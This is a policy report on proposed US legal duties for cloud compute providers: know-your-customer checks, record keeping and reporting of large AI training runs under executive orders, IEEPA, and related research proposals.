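# Compute providers' possible legal duties to safeguard AI systems and critical infrastructure under US executive policy

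## Compute providers, the duties proposed for them, and what gives a duty legal force

Compute providers are companies that give others access to large-scale computing power, usually through the cloud. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, and many rent those chips because buying, housing and powering them is so expensive. The provider guards the building where valuable models are stored. It also knows, at least roughly, who its customers are and how much computing power they use, and it can cut off their access.

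Since 2021, US officials and researchers have proposed turning these abilities into duties. Some proposals would protect AI systems from thieves, and others would protect critical infrastructure from attackers who rent American computers. Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm the country, such as power, water, hospitals and banking. The proposals range in form from a company's public promise to a federal regulation, and whether a provider must comply depends on the form at least as much as on the wording.

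### Who the providers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some owners. Specialist clouds known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, mainly rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the world's AI work. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts the neoclouds' combined revenue for 2025 at more than $25 billion.

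AI developers can be customers or providers of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware. SpaceX, which also has an AI lab, now rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

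*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts a company that computes only for itself as a compute provider, because an AI company could otherwise escape a duty by labeling its own use "internal." US officials have worked with a narrower legal definition, which covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a cloud service that rents out processing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. *Executive Order 13984* (2021) limits the term to services "offered to a consumer" who can run software of their own choosing. That wording includes free trials and whole machines rented to one customer. It excludes chatbots, because the user gets a finished product, and chips that Meta runs for its own use. A duty that applies to IaaS accounts can therefore cover a developer that rents computing power but not an equally powerful developer that owns its chips.

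### How much computing a frontier model takes

Many proposals apply only to frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability for their time, and identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a computing cluster, a group of many chips with fast links that let them work on one task. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for training runs.

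To see what that number means in practice, assume that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 69 million chip-hours

At the assumed speed, 100,000 chips would take about 694 hours, or 29 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. At half that speed, the run would take twice as long. A larger fleet would take much less time. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used all of it on a single run at the assumed speed, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours.

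Chip-hours matter because providers already bill by them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can convert its invoices into total operations. The result is an upper limit, and the same 69 million chip-hours could be one giant training run, a dozen smaller ones, or a finished model answering users' questions. If a customer splits the work evenly between two clouds, each provider sees only half of it.

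### What a provider can see

A provider normally holds a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, and records which machines the customer rented and for how long. For maintenance, it also monitors power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some providers log how heavily each chip is used. It does not normally look at the customer's code, data or model. Heim and colleagues based this account on privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers, and found that providers access customer data only if the customer agrees, cluster maintenance requires it or the law compels them.

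A cloud company can probably tell that someone is training a very large model, but not what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Some newer chips have a sealed mode in which a customer could prove one such fact while keeping everything else hidden, but Heim and colleagues described the technique as unproven in commercial use. Customers can fake much of the identity information a provider holds, but it is very hard for them to alter billing data on the hardware they used.

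Detecting training by its outward signs is now a research field. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated both billing records and this kind of classification as deployable now with cooperative customers, but noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine routine measurements every second, including temperature, memory use and power draw, from Nvidia chips during 1,404 runs. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. It averaged about 95% on families of disguise it had not been exposed to before, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest cases.

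An operator could falsify those readings because they come from the chip's own software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) avoided that weakness by clamping an external probe on a single chip's power supply, and reached 97% accuracy.

These results are strong, but Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands. When no jobs were disguised, their classifier mislabeled about 3% of the harmless jobs as training. At that rate, a provider that checked 10,000 harmless jobs would raise about 300 false alarms. Heim and colleagues had already warned that an error rate of 5% might be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. A flag from such a classifier is a reason to question a customer, but weak grounds for cutting off their service.

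### The duties

A few duties recur across the proposals. One is to secure the facilities and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Usually the provider handles guards, locks, firmware updates and firewalls, while the customer controls its staff's access and protects its data. Heim and colleagues judged that this arrangement, if both parties carry it out well, holds off most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. A security duty on the provider alone would not cover the customer's access controls or data protection.

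The duty to identify customers, which banks call know your customer (KYC), requires a provider to establish and check who a customer is before and while serving them. If the customer is a company, the provider may have to find the person who ultimately owns it. The accompanying record-keeping duty requires the provider to store payment details, access logs and usage figures so that investigators can later connect a machine with a person.

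Heim and colleagues rightly treat reporting to government as separate from the other steps. A provider can hold years of records that no official sees without a warrant. A reporting duty requires it to send information without being asked, for example when a customer starts a very large training run. This intrudes much more on the customer, even if the data are identical.

The last duty is to refuse or end service. Cloud computing gives a government a form of control that hardware export rules lack because, as Egan and Heim observe, a provider can suspend an account at any moment, but nobody can recall a chip or control its use after export.

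The proposed duties differ in whom they protect and from whom. Some address theft of model weights, where the customer is the potential victim and the remedy lies in the provider's own defenses. Others address attacks launched from rented servers against targets such as hospitals or power grids, where the customer is the suspect and the victim is a third party with no contract with the provider. In Executive Order 13984, President Trump described foreign attackers who rent American servers, sometimes through resellers, and who move to new machines and destroy the evidence before investigators can get information through legal process. Stronger data center security does not stop these attackers, because they are paying customers, and identity checks do little against a thief who steals model weights without ever opening an account.

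A frontier developer also stands out because it uses tens of millions of chip-hours, while an attacker may need only a few ordinary servers. A rule aimed at attackers therefore has to cover small accounts, so it burdens far more customers than a rule for frontier developers would.

The two aims overlap if hospitals and utilities come to depend on an AI model to operate, because securing the model then also protects critical infrastructure. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services across the country.

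### What gives a duty legal force

The same duty can appear in any of five kinds of instrument, which rank roughly from least to most binding on a company.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a breach can cost a company |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | No one in law, as a rule; the companies that made it in reputation | Embarrassment |
| Executive order addressed to agencies | Federal officials | Nothing, until an agency uses a power over the company |
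| Condition of a contract, license or lease | The party that accepted it | The contract, license or lease, and any penalties attached to it |
| Agency rule under a delegated power | Everyone within the rule's scope | The penalties that the underlying statute allows |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | The penalties that Congress sets |

Voluntary commitments are the weakest kind of duty. Egan and Heim noted that the safety and security promises seven AI companies made in 2023 were unenforceable and unlikely to change what the rest of the industry did. A condition in a contract has consequences, but only for a company that wants what the government is offering. For example, a cloud company must meet the standards of FedRAMP, the federal government's security program for cloud services, only if it wants federal agencies' business.

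Executive orders cause the most confusion because they read like law. An executive order is a written presidential direction, usually to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if its power comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress. In the standard case, from 1952, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither source of power supported it. In a separate opinion that still guides the courts, Justice Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action conflicts with the will of Congress, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

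An executive order can bind private parties directly if a statute authorizes it to, but orders more often direct government officials. A 1957 House committee study, which the Congressional Research Service (2001) quotes, found that executive orders usually affect private individuals "only indirectly."

Executive Order 13984 shows what "indirectly" means. President Trump signed it on January 19, 2021, giving the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations that would require US cloud companies to check the identities of their foreign customers. The order had not yet required anything of the companies themselves, so a company that did not check its foreign customers' identities on January 20 did not violate it.

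The duty binds the company only if an agency writes a rule under a power that Congress has delegated. Most of the relevant powers come from three statutes: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers dealings with foreign persons in a declared emergency; the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on the defense industrial base; and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018.

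A duty's legal force also depends on the type of rule. A proposed rule is open for comment and binds nobody, while an interim final rule takes effect before the agency takes comments. Commerce published its proposal for cloud identity checks in January 2024, three years after the order. AGORA, a database of AI policy, still lists the proposal as neither enacted nor final in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the document. By contrast, Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), filed an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026. That rule was in force three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

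The type of legal instrument that creates a duty also affects how long the duty lasts. Any later president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Undoing a final rule generally takes another rulemaking, and repealing a statute takes an act of Congress.

Five questions are enough to place any measure:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do?
3. Which legal power supports it?
4. What is the penalty for a breach?
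5. Is it in force?

Executive Order 13984 directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose a rule under IEEPA requiring cloud companies to check their customers. The order was in force on the day it was signed, but cloud companies had no duty to check customers that day and faced no penalty for not doing so.

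## Identifying foreign cloud customers, 2021 to 2024

### The order of January 2021

Foreign hackers who rent American servers can make their attacks look domestic and move on before investigators catch up. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, criminals also trade in stolen cloud accounts, many of them dormant. On the day President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, then national security adviser O'Brien (2021) called the problem a "longstanding, critical, security loophole."

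Executive Order 13984 directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose two sets of rules. The first would require US IaaS providers to verify the identity of every foreign person who opens or keeps an account. Providers would keep records of each customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses, dates, and times of their logins.

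The second set would let the Secretary impose "special measures," which are bans or conditions on accounts. A measure could apply to one foreign person with a pattern of using US cloud services for attacks or reselling them to attackers, or to a whole country if a significant number of people there did the same. Before acting against a country, the Secretary would have to consider whether it has a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence, and how well that cooperation has worked. The Secretary would also have to weigh the competitive harm to American providers.

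Under a condition President Trump added, the Secretary may not impose a special measure until 180 days after Commerce issues final rules on identity checks. Commerce has issued no final rule, so the power to cut off named attackers or countries under this order also remains unused.

Commerce missed the order's 180-day deadline, which ran out in July 2021, by about two and a half years. In September 2021 the department published an advance notice, a list of questions that comes before a proposal, and received 21 comments. It published the proposal on January 29, 2024.

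### The addition of October 2023

By then President Biden had added a second purpose through Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. It directed Commerce to propose requiring IaaS providers to report any foreign person who uses their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also directed Commerce to make US providers responsible for identity checks by foreign companies that resell their cloud services.

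The order left Commerce to set the technical definition of such a model and provided a default until then. A model met the default definition if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP on a cluster in a single data center, with fast internal links and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP per second.

This added a duty to report to the government, whereas the 2021 order had asked only for checks and records. A foreign customer that trained a large enough model on rented American chips would have been reported even if it had done nothing suspicious, so the duty would have covered a Canadian university as well as a hostile intelligence service.

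### Who and what the 2024 proposal covered

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a single rule to implement both orders. The rule would have covered any "United States person" that offers IaaS, including US resellers. Commerce interpreted IaaS to include content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their readers), proxy services and the systems that translate web addresses into numerical ones. It excluded companies that only register domain names, because they provide no computing.

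A US company's foreign branch would have counted as a US provider, but a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary would not have. Several commenters had argued in 2021 that including subsidiaries would go beyond the president's order, and Commerce agreed. A subsidiary with its own data centers abroad could therefore have served foreign customers without checking their identities. One that resold its parent's service would probably have counted as a foreign reseller.

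Commerce estimated that about 25 companies sell IaaS directly in the United States and that four of them dominate the market. It could not say how many resellers there are, so it used the number of US firms that resell telecommunications services, 1,812, as an upper limit. It acknowledged that most of those firms probably do not sell cloud computing.

### What a provider would have had to do

Each provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to its size and risks. The provider would first have had to establish whether a customer was a US person. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the identity rules would not have applied to the account.

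The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a customer or who "exercises substantial control" over it. Commerce asked for comments on what substantial control should mean. The provision matters because a hacker can easily register a shell company, and checking only the company's name would not reveal who controls it.

For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider had to collect nearly everything on the 2021 order's list before opening the account. Commerce left out national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary, and added the locations from which the customer would use the service. The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means it chose, until it could "form a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The program had to specify when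 the provider would refuse an account, restrict or monitor it while checks continued, or close it. The provider had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

Commerce was less clear about what providers must do with American customers. Its explanation of the rule described collecting the basic data from all prospective customers and verifying only the foreign ones. The rule text requires the full list of data only from foreign customers and owners, but it also requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person. A provider that took the due diligence requirement seriously would have to check Americans too.

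Foreign resellers needed programs of their own, and the US provider was responsible for them. If the provider learned that a reseller had not fixed a faulty program, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce could demand a copy of any program, including a reseller's, and the provider had ten days to hand it over.

Every year the provider would have certified to Commerce that it had reviewed its program and updated it for new threats. The certification would also have included the number of customers, a list of all foreign resellers, the tools the provider used to detect attacks and large training runs, and the number of foreign accounts it had been unable to verify, with the date it would shut each one down.

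### The exemption

A provider could avoid most of these requirements by running what Commerce called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider lists warning signs, such as identity documents that look false or unusual activity in an account, watches all customers for them, and responds by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Senior management has to approve and oversee the program.

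The Secretary would decide each application after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Voluntarily helping law enforcement would count in a provider's favor, as would belonging to a consortium that pools warning signs without exposing customers' data. The Institute for Security and Technology recommended a consortium approach in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*.

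The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time, and exempt providers would still have had to file reports on AI training.

### Reports on AI training

The proposal would have required a provider to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The proposal set no numerical threshold for how large a covered model had to be. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions in separate interpretive rules that it could update as technology changed.

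The duty depended on "knowledge," which Commerce borrowed from its export regulations. The term includes both certainty and awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a provider could not protect itself by choosing not to look at a contract for tens of thousands of chips. The definition does not by itself require providers to inspect customers' work, which they do not normally do. But providers were under pressure to monitor because they had to describe in a yearly certification how they detect large training runs.

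Commerce gave four examples of reportable transactions. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer, pays partly in credits for its own cloud, and has reason to believe the developer will use them on a covered model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building. The company training the model, not the building's owner, has to report the transaction.

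### One customer, from sign-up to report

Suppose that Tejo Labs, a fictional AI company in Lisbon, had applied for an account with a US provider under the proposed rule. Its chief scientist owns 40% of the shares, an American investor owns 25%, the chief executive owns 15%, and employees hold the rest in small amounts. The scientist and the investor would be beneficial owners because each owns at least 25%. The chief executive owns less but runs the company, and so would probably qualify through substantial control.

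The provider collects details about Tejo Labs and its two Portuguese owners. It might check the company against Portugal's business register and ask the owners for passports. The American investor's stake does not exempt the account, since the other owners are foreign. If a new investor bought 30%, Tejo Labs would have to tell the provider, which would then verify that investor.

Tejo Labs rents a few servers for a year to host its website. The provider keeps a file on Tejo Labs but sends Commerce nothing about the company.

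On June 1 of the following year, Tejo Labs signs a contract for 120,000 chips for 30 days, starting in September, to train a model. At the speed assumed earlier in this report, 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip, the run comes to:

120,000 chips × 30 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP

If each chip has a theoretical top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the cluster reaches 1.2 × 10^20. Both figures exceed the default in the 2023 order. If Commerce had adopted that default, the signed contract would have been a covered transaction and the provider would have had to report it by June 16, well before training began. If Tejo Labs had bought through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had until June 16 to report to the provider, and the provider until July 1 to report to Commerce.

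The report would name Tejo Labs and its owners, estimate the number of operations, give the start and end dates and identify the chips. It would also describe how Tejo Labs protects its model weights and list any serious security breaches in the previous four years. A provider would not ordinarily have reason to know these last two items, so it would have to ask. Commerce could ask further questions, and the provider would have 15 days to answer them. Tejo Labs would not need anyone's approval to start training.

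A 15-day run on the same chips would use about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If Tejo Labs extended the run to 30 days in mid-September, the transaction would become reportable at that point.

The penalties came from IEEPA, the emergency-powers act behind the proposal. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 30-day contract is worth about $173 million, so a provider that failed to report it could have faced a penalty of up to $346 million. Willful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

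### What IEEPA allows

The president may use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. President Obama declared the emergency these rules rely on in April 2015, and his successors have kept renewing it. The March 2024 renewal notice, reproduced in Visual Compliance (2024), defines the threat as malicious cyber activity by people located "in whole or in substantial part, outside the United States."

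Once an emergency exists, the statute lets the president regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It also expressly allows the president to demand records and reports about those dealings. Requiring a provider to check a foreign customer's identity, keep a record of it or refuse the customer an account fits that language fairly well.

IEEPA's requirement of a foreign link explains much of the proposal's odd design. Commerce could reach Tejo Labs, but not an American company that trained the same model on the same chips or an American criminal who rented a server to attack a hospital. The rule therefore had to separate foreign customers from domestic ones, and, as the critics pointed out, providers are bad at telling them apart.

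IEEPA also gives the president no power to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of information and informational materials such as publications, films and news feeds. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the video app TikTok. Identity checks are probably safe from this objection, because they do not stop anyone from sending or receiving information, and rented processing power is not a publication. A special measure against an entire country seems more vulnerable, because a ban on accounts would affect foreign newspapers and video sites that use American servers, as well as hackers.

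In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Court reasoned that the act's words "regulate . . . importation" do not include that power. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the 6–3 decision as separating the power to regulate from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

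On that reading, the ruling does little to threaten identity checks, which raise no revenue. According to the dissent, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, neither the plaintiffs nor the Court disputed the president's power to impose quotas or total embargoes on imports in an emergency. Refusing to serve a foreign attacker is much more like an embargo than a tax. Still, a court that reads IEEPA's verbs this closely might be skeptical of the proposal's most far-reaching parts, especially any duty to collect data from Americans in order to identify foreign customers.

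### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 posed a more immediate problem. It generally bars providers of electronic communications and remote computing from giving customer records to the government without an exception such as the customer's consent or a legal demand like a warrant or subpoena. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued that a rule requiring disclosure without legal process conflicts with the act. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American infrastructure but told Commerce that some of the required reports would "compel violations" of the act.

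The objection applies mainly to the AI training reports. Under the identity rules, a provider keeps its customers' files and sends Commerce a description of its procedures, along with totals and some details of accounts it could not verify. In a training report, the provider gives a federal agency a named customer's address, payment details and log-in records without a subpoena.

Commerce responded to privacy concerns in the 2021 comments by saying that it had tried to respect national and international law, because the data was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. It did not explain which exemption would cover the training reports. Providers might have made consent a condition of opening an account, or Commerce might have argued that IEEPA's power to demand reports overrides the older privacy rule. Either approach would risk a lawsuit. Congress could remove the conflict by amending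 the law, but the president could not do so by executive order.

### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Commerce estimated that compliance would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unknown number of resellers. The department estimated that an employee would take an average of 20 minutes to identify, verify and record a customer. It did not estimate the benefits in dollars, saying it lacked the data.

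In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an innovation policy think tank, gave reasons to doubt the 20-minute figure. ITIF observed that few countries have widely used electronic identity systems, so staff would have to examine scanned documents remotely, in many languages, without the training to spot forgeries. Cloud customers expect to start work within minutes, and delays might send them to foreign competitors.

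Stored scans of identity documents would also give thieves a new target. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) raised this concern on behalf of consumers and added that the checks would threaten free speech online. Commerce responded by requiring encryption or similar protection, limiting access to staff who need it, and dropping the national identification numbers. These measures reduce the harm from a breach, but a provider that verifies customers by passport would still have to keep a copy or description of each passport.

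Critics expected trouble with Europe in particular. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transatlantic data transfers because of American surveillance law, and European regulators have examined American cloud companies closely ever since. ITIF predicted that governments such as France's would cite the new reports as a reason to favor domestic providers. It also objected that foreign companies have legitimate trade secrets in their AI work and do not want their cloud provider to describe that work to the US government.

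It is hard to know how many customers would leave. One company told the president's telecommunications advisory committee that another government's identity rules had significantly hurt its business there because customers would not supply the extra information. This is a single account from a company with a stake in the outcome, but it is better evidence than the general warnings because it describes something that happened.

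### The advisory committee's report

That committee, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), consists largely of technology and telecommunications executives who advise the president. In December 2022, the White House asked it to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. NSTAC approved its recommendations in September 2023, four months before Commerce published the proposal. The draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that the identity checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" that abuse.

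Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

- Providers cannot quickly and accurately separate foreign customers from domestic ones during routine online sign-ups. Neither the companies nor the government agencies that briefed the committee had a consistent way to do it.
- A rule that applies only to foreigners gives attackers a reason to look American, which they can do with compromised US internet addresses, private network services, or American phone numbers and street addresses.
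- The attackers who worry investigators most, those working for foreign states, are also the best at this. They can break into someone else's account instead of opening one.
- Demand for convincing false identities would rise, and the market for stolen ones would grow with it.
- Some attackers would move to uncooperative hosts abroad, where American police cannot serve a subpoena.

NSTAC preferred that providers detect abusive behavior, regardless of who was responsible for it. It recommended that government and industry first agree on best practices, and that Commerce base exemptions on them before requiring anyone to collect data.

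The study drew a hostile reaction in parts of Washington. *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*, Suzanne Smalley's article for the security news outlet The Record, identified the study's leaders as Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan. Microsoft also had a seat on the committee. An unnamed senior official replied that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, especially when those customers could do harm. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a congressional commission on cybersecurity, found the study disappointing and wondered whether the industry accepted any need for higher standards. An Amazon spokesperson said the committee's members had approved the recommendations unanimously and that Schmidt had taken part as an adviser to the government.

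The companies that would have paid for identity checks had a conflict of interest in helping to write a report against them, but the argument about evasion could still be right. A government briefer told the committee that they had no data on whether the requirement would be useful, and acknowledged that attackers often change their methods when new rules arrive.

Commerce responded to some of the criticism. NSTAC had complained that the plan did not clearly deal with customers of foreign resellers, and the proposal covered them. The exemption for abuse-deterrence programs also comes close to what NSTAC wanted. ITIF thought the exemption did not go far enough. It wanted a broad, lasting exemption for companies with good security and extra duties only for those with bad security, which would have reversed the proposal's default.

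### Whether identity checks work

In support of the checks, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that providers have too little reason to check customers on their own because they may not bear the full social cost of the anonymous accounts they sell. Supporters also argued that records help investigators after an attack, which Commerce listed among the rule's purposes. Records can help even when a customer gives a false name, because an investigator can still compare payment methods and internet addresses across accounts. Some government officials told NSTAC that standard records would improve threat monitoring, while companies replied that nobody had shown any benefit to investigations.

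ITIF doubted that customer checks at cloud companies would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state that has entered the networks of American critical infrastructure to prepare for disruptive attacks in a crisis. The doubt seems justified for such a patient group, which used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' systems for at least five years. The checks would probably be a greater obstacle to a less capable criminal who opens a new account every week.

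The law firm Steptoe noted that the proposed customer identification programs resemble those that certain financial institutions already run to prevent money laundering. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity official in the Obama administration, told The Record that banks' programs cost their industry billions of dollars after the September 11 attacks. He thought the expense might be worthwhile for cloud companies too, but wanted to know whether something cheaper would achieve the same result.

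There is little evidence of what banks' spending on customer checks achieved. NSTAC could not obtain data or a study that would support a comparison, and some financial companies told it that their own checks were of limited use. Banking and cloud computing also differ in ways that make checks harder for cloud providers. A bank sees the content of a transaction, whereas a cloud provider generally does not see what its customer is running. Opening a bank account also takes longer than opening a cloud account. Finally, the law shields banks from liability when they report suspicious customers, and ITIF said cloud providers would not have had this protection.

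The objection about evasion is weaker when the customer is training a frontier model. A hacker who needs one server can pay with a stolen card, but a company that wants 120,000 chips for a month has to negotiate a contract worth well over $100 million, and someone at the provider will want to know who is paying. A hostile buyer could still hide behind a shell company or split the work among several providers, but that takes money and planning. The identity checks were therefore probably better suited to identifying foreign customers who train frontier models, the purpose added in 2023, than to their original purpose of stopping hackers. However, Commerce had a weaker legal basis for the 2023 purpose, because of the Stored Communications Act and because a later president could withdraw the instruction.

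### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Writing that day in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected final rules before the end of the year. None had appeared by March 2025, the date of the copy used for the AGORA database's entry, so the entry does not show whether Commerce has since withdrawn the proposal or left it pending. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a separate export control and did not finalize the 2024 proposal.

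President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 (2023) in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the AI training reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order, Executive Order 13984 (2021), which remained in effect. A 2025 presidential message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, cited that order among the amendments to the continuing cyber emergency. The proposal's formal list of legal authorities also includes Executive Order 13984 but not Executive Order 14110. To keep the training reports, Commerce would have to justify them as a way to deter foreign hackers under Executive Order 13984, which does not mention AI.

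Both presidents' orders required the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, which the department did in January 2024, but neither order required a final rule. Until a final rule takes effect, providers do not have to carry out the identity checks. If Commerce issues one, it expects to require compliance within a year of publication.

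## The research case for duties on compute providers, 2023 to 2024

While Commerce was preparing its rule for foreign customers, researchers proposed duties that would cover only very large users of computing power, both American and foreign. Egan and Heim published a plan for identity checks in October 2023, and Heim and colleagues expanded the idea into four roles for compute providers in March 2024. Parts of these proposals would require powers that Congress has not given to any agency.

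### Identity checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim started from a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. A bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to take business from American companies and push Chinese customers toward other suppliers.

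Egan and Heim preferred a control that varied with the size of the rental. A cloud provider can approve a small rental, refuse the same customer a large one, and change the limit next month, whereas a buyer of exported chips may later combine them with thousands of others. They wanted Commerce to require providers to get a license before supplying computing above a threshold to companies on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.

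Researchers also saw computing as a good point at which to oversee American developers. The computation used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and few companies could supply it. Customers that large negotiate their contracts, so a provider can ask questions before training starts. The argument about scale still holds. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes frontier training as requiring massive clusters, and cites projections that the largest cloud companies' capital spending could pass $1 trillion by 2027.

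Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so any company above the threshold could afford to comply. Officials would review the threshold regularly. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing than a frontier developer.

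The checks resemble those a bank runs on a high-risk corporate client. The provider would collect the customer's registration papers, the names of its directors and owners, and a general description of how it planned to use the chips. The provider would compare the answers with government registries and later watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would keep records of both approvals and refusals.

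Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include a sanctions listing, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for much more computing power than the leading models had needed. A reputable American company preparing the next frontier model could also make such a request, so the reports would give officials early notice of advances in AI.

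Egan and Heim doubted that rules alone would be enough, because US regulators did not enforce bank reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low until they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. The researchers recommended meaningful fines and suggested spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

Their legal plan was weaker. They advised Commerce to build on Executive Order 13984 and, if that was not enough, advised the president to issue another order "explicitly granting authority" for the scheme. They thought a new order would probably be needed to reach companies that run their own computing. But another order could not by itself create power over American companies. Heim and colleagues, a group that included both researchers, addressed this problem more directly. They noted that IEEPA applies to dealings with foreign persons, and that the DPA lets the government demand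 information for studies of the industrial base but does not set up continuing checks on developers. They concluded that the full scheme would probably need new legislation.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues argued that compute providers should act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They compared these roles to the duties of airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

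As a record keeper, a compute provider preserves information, most of which it already collects. Investigators could use the records after an incident, and officials could track trends in AI development if providers gave them totals for many customers.

A compute provider acting as a verifier has to compare what customers say with what they do. If the law required developers to notify the government before a very large training run, the provider could ask for proof of the notice before releasing the chips. If the customer had declared ten small runs but the activity on the machines looked like one large run, the provider would ask for an explanation and could refer the case to a regulator.

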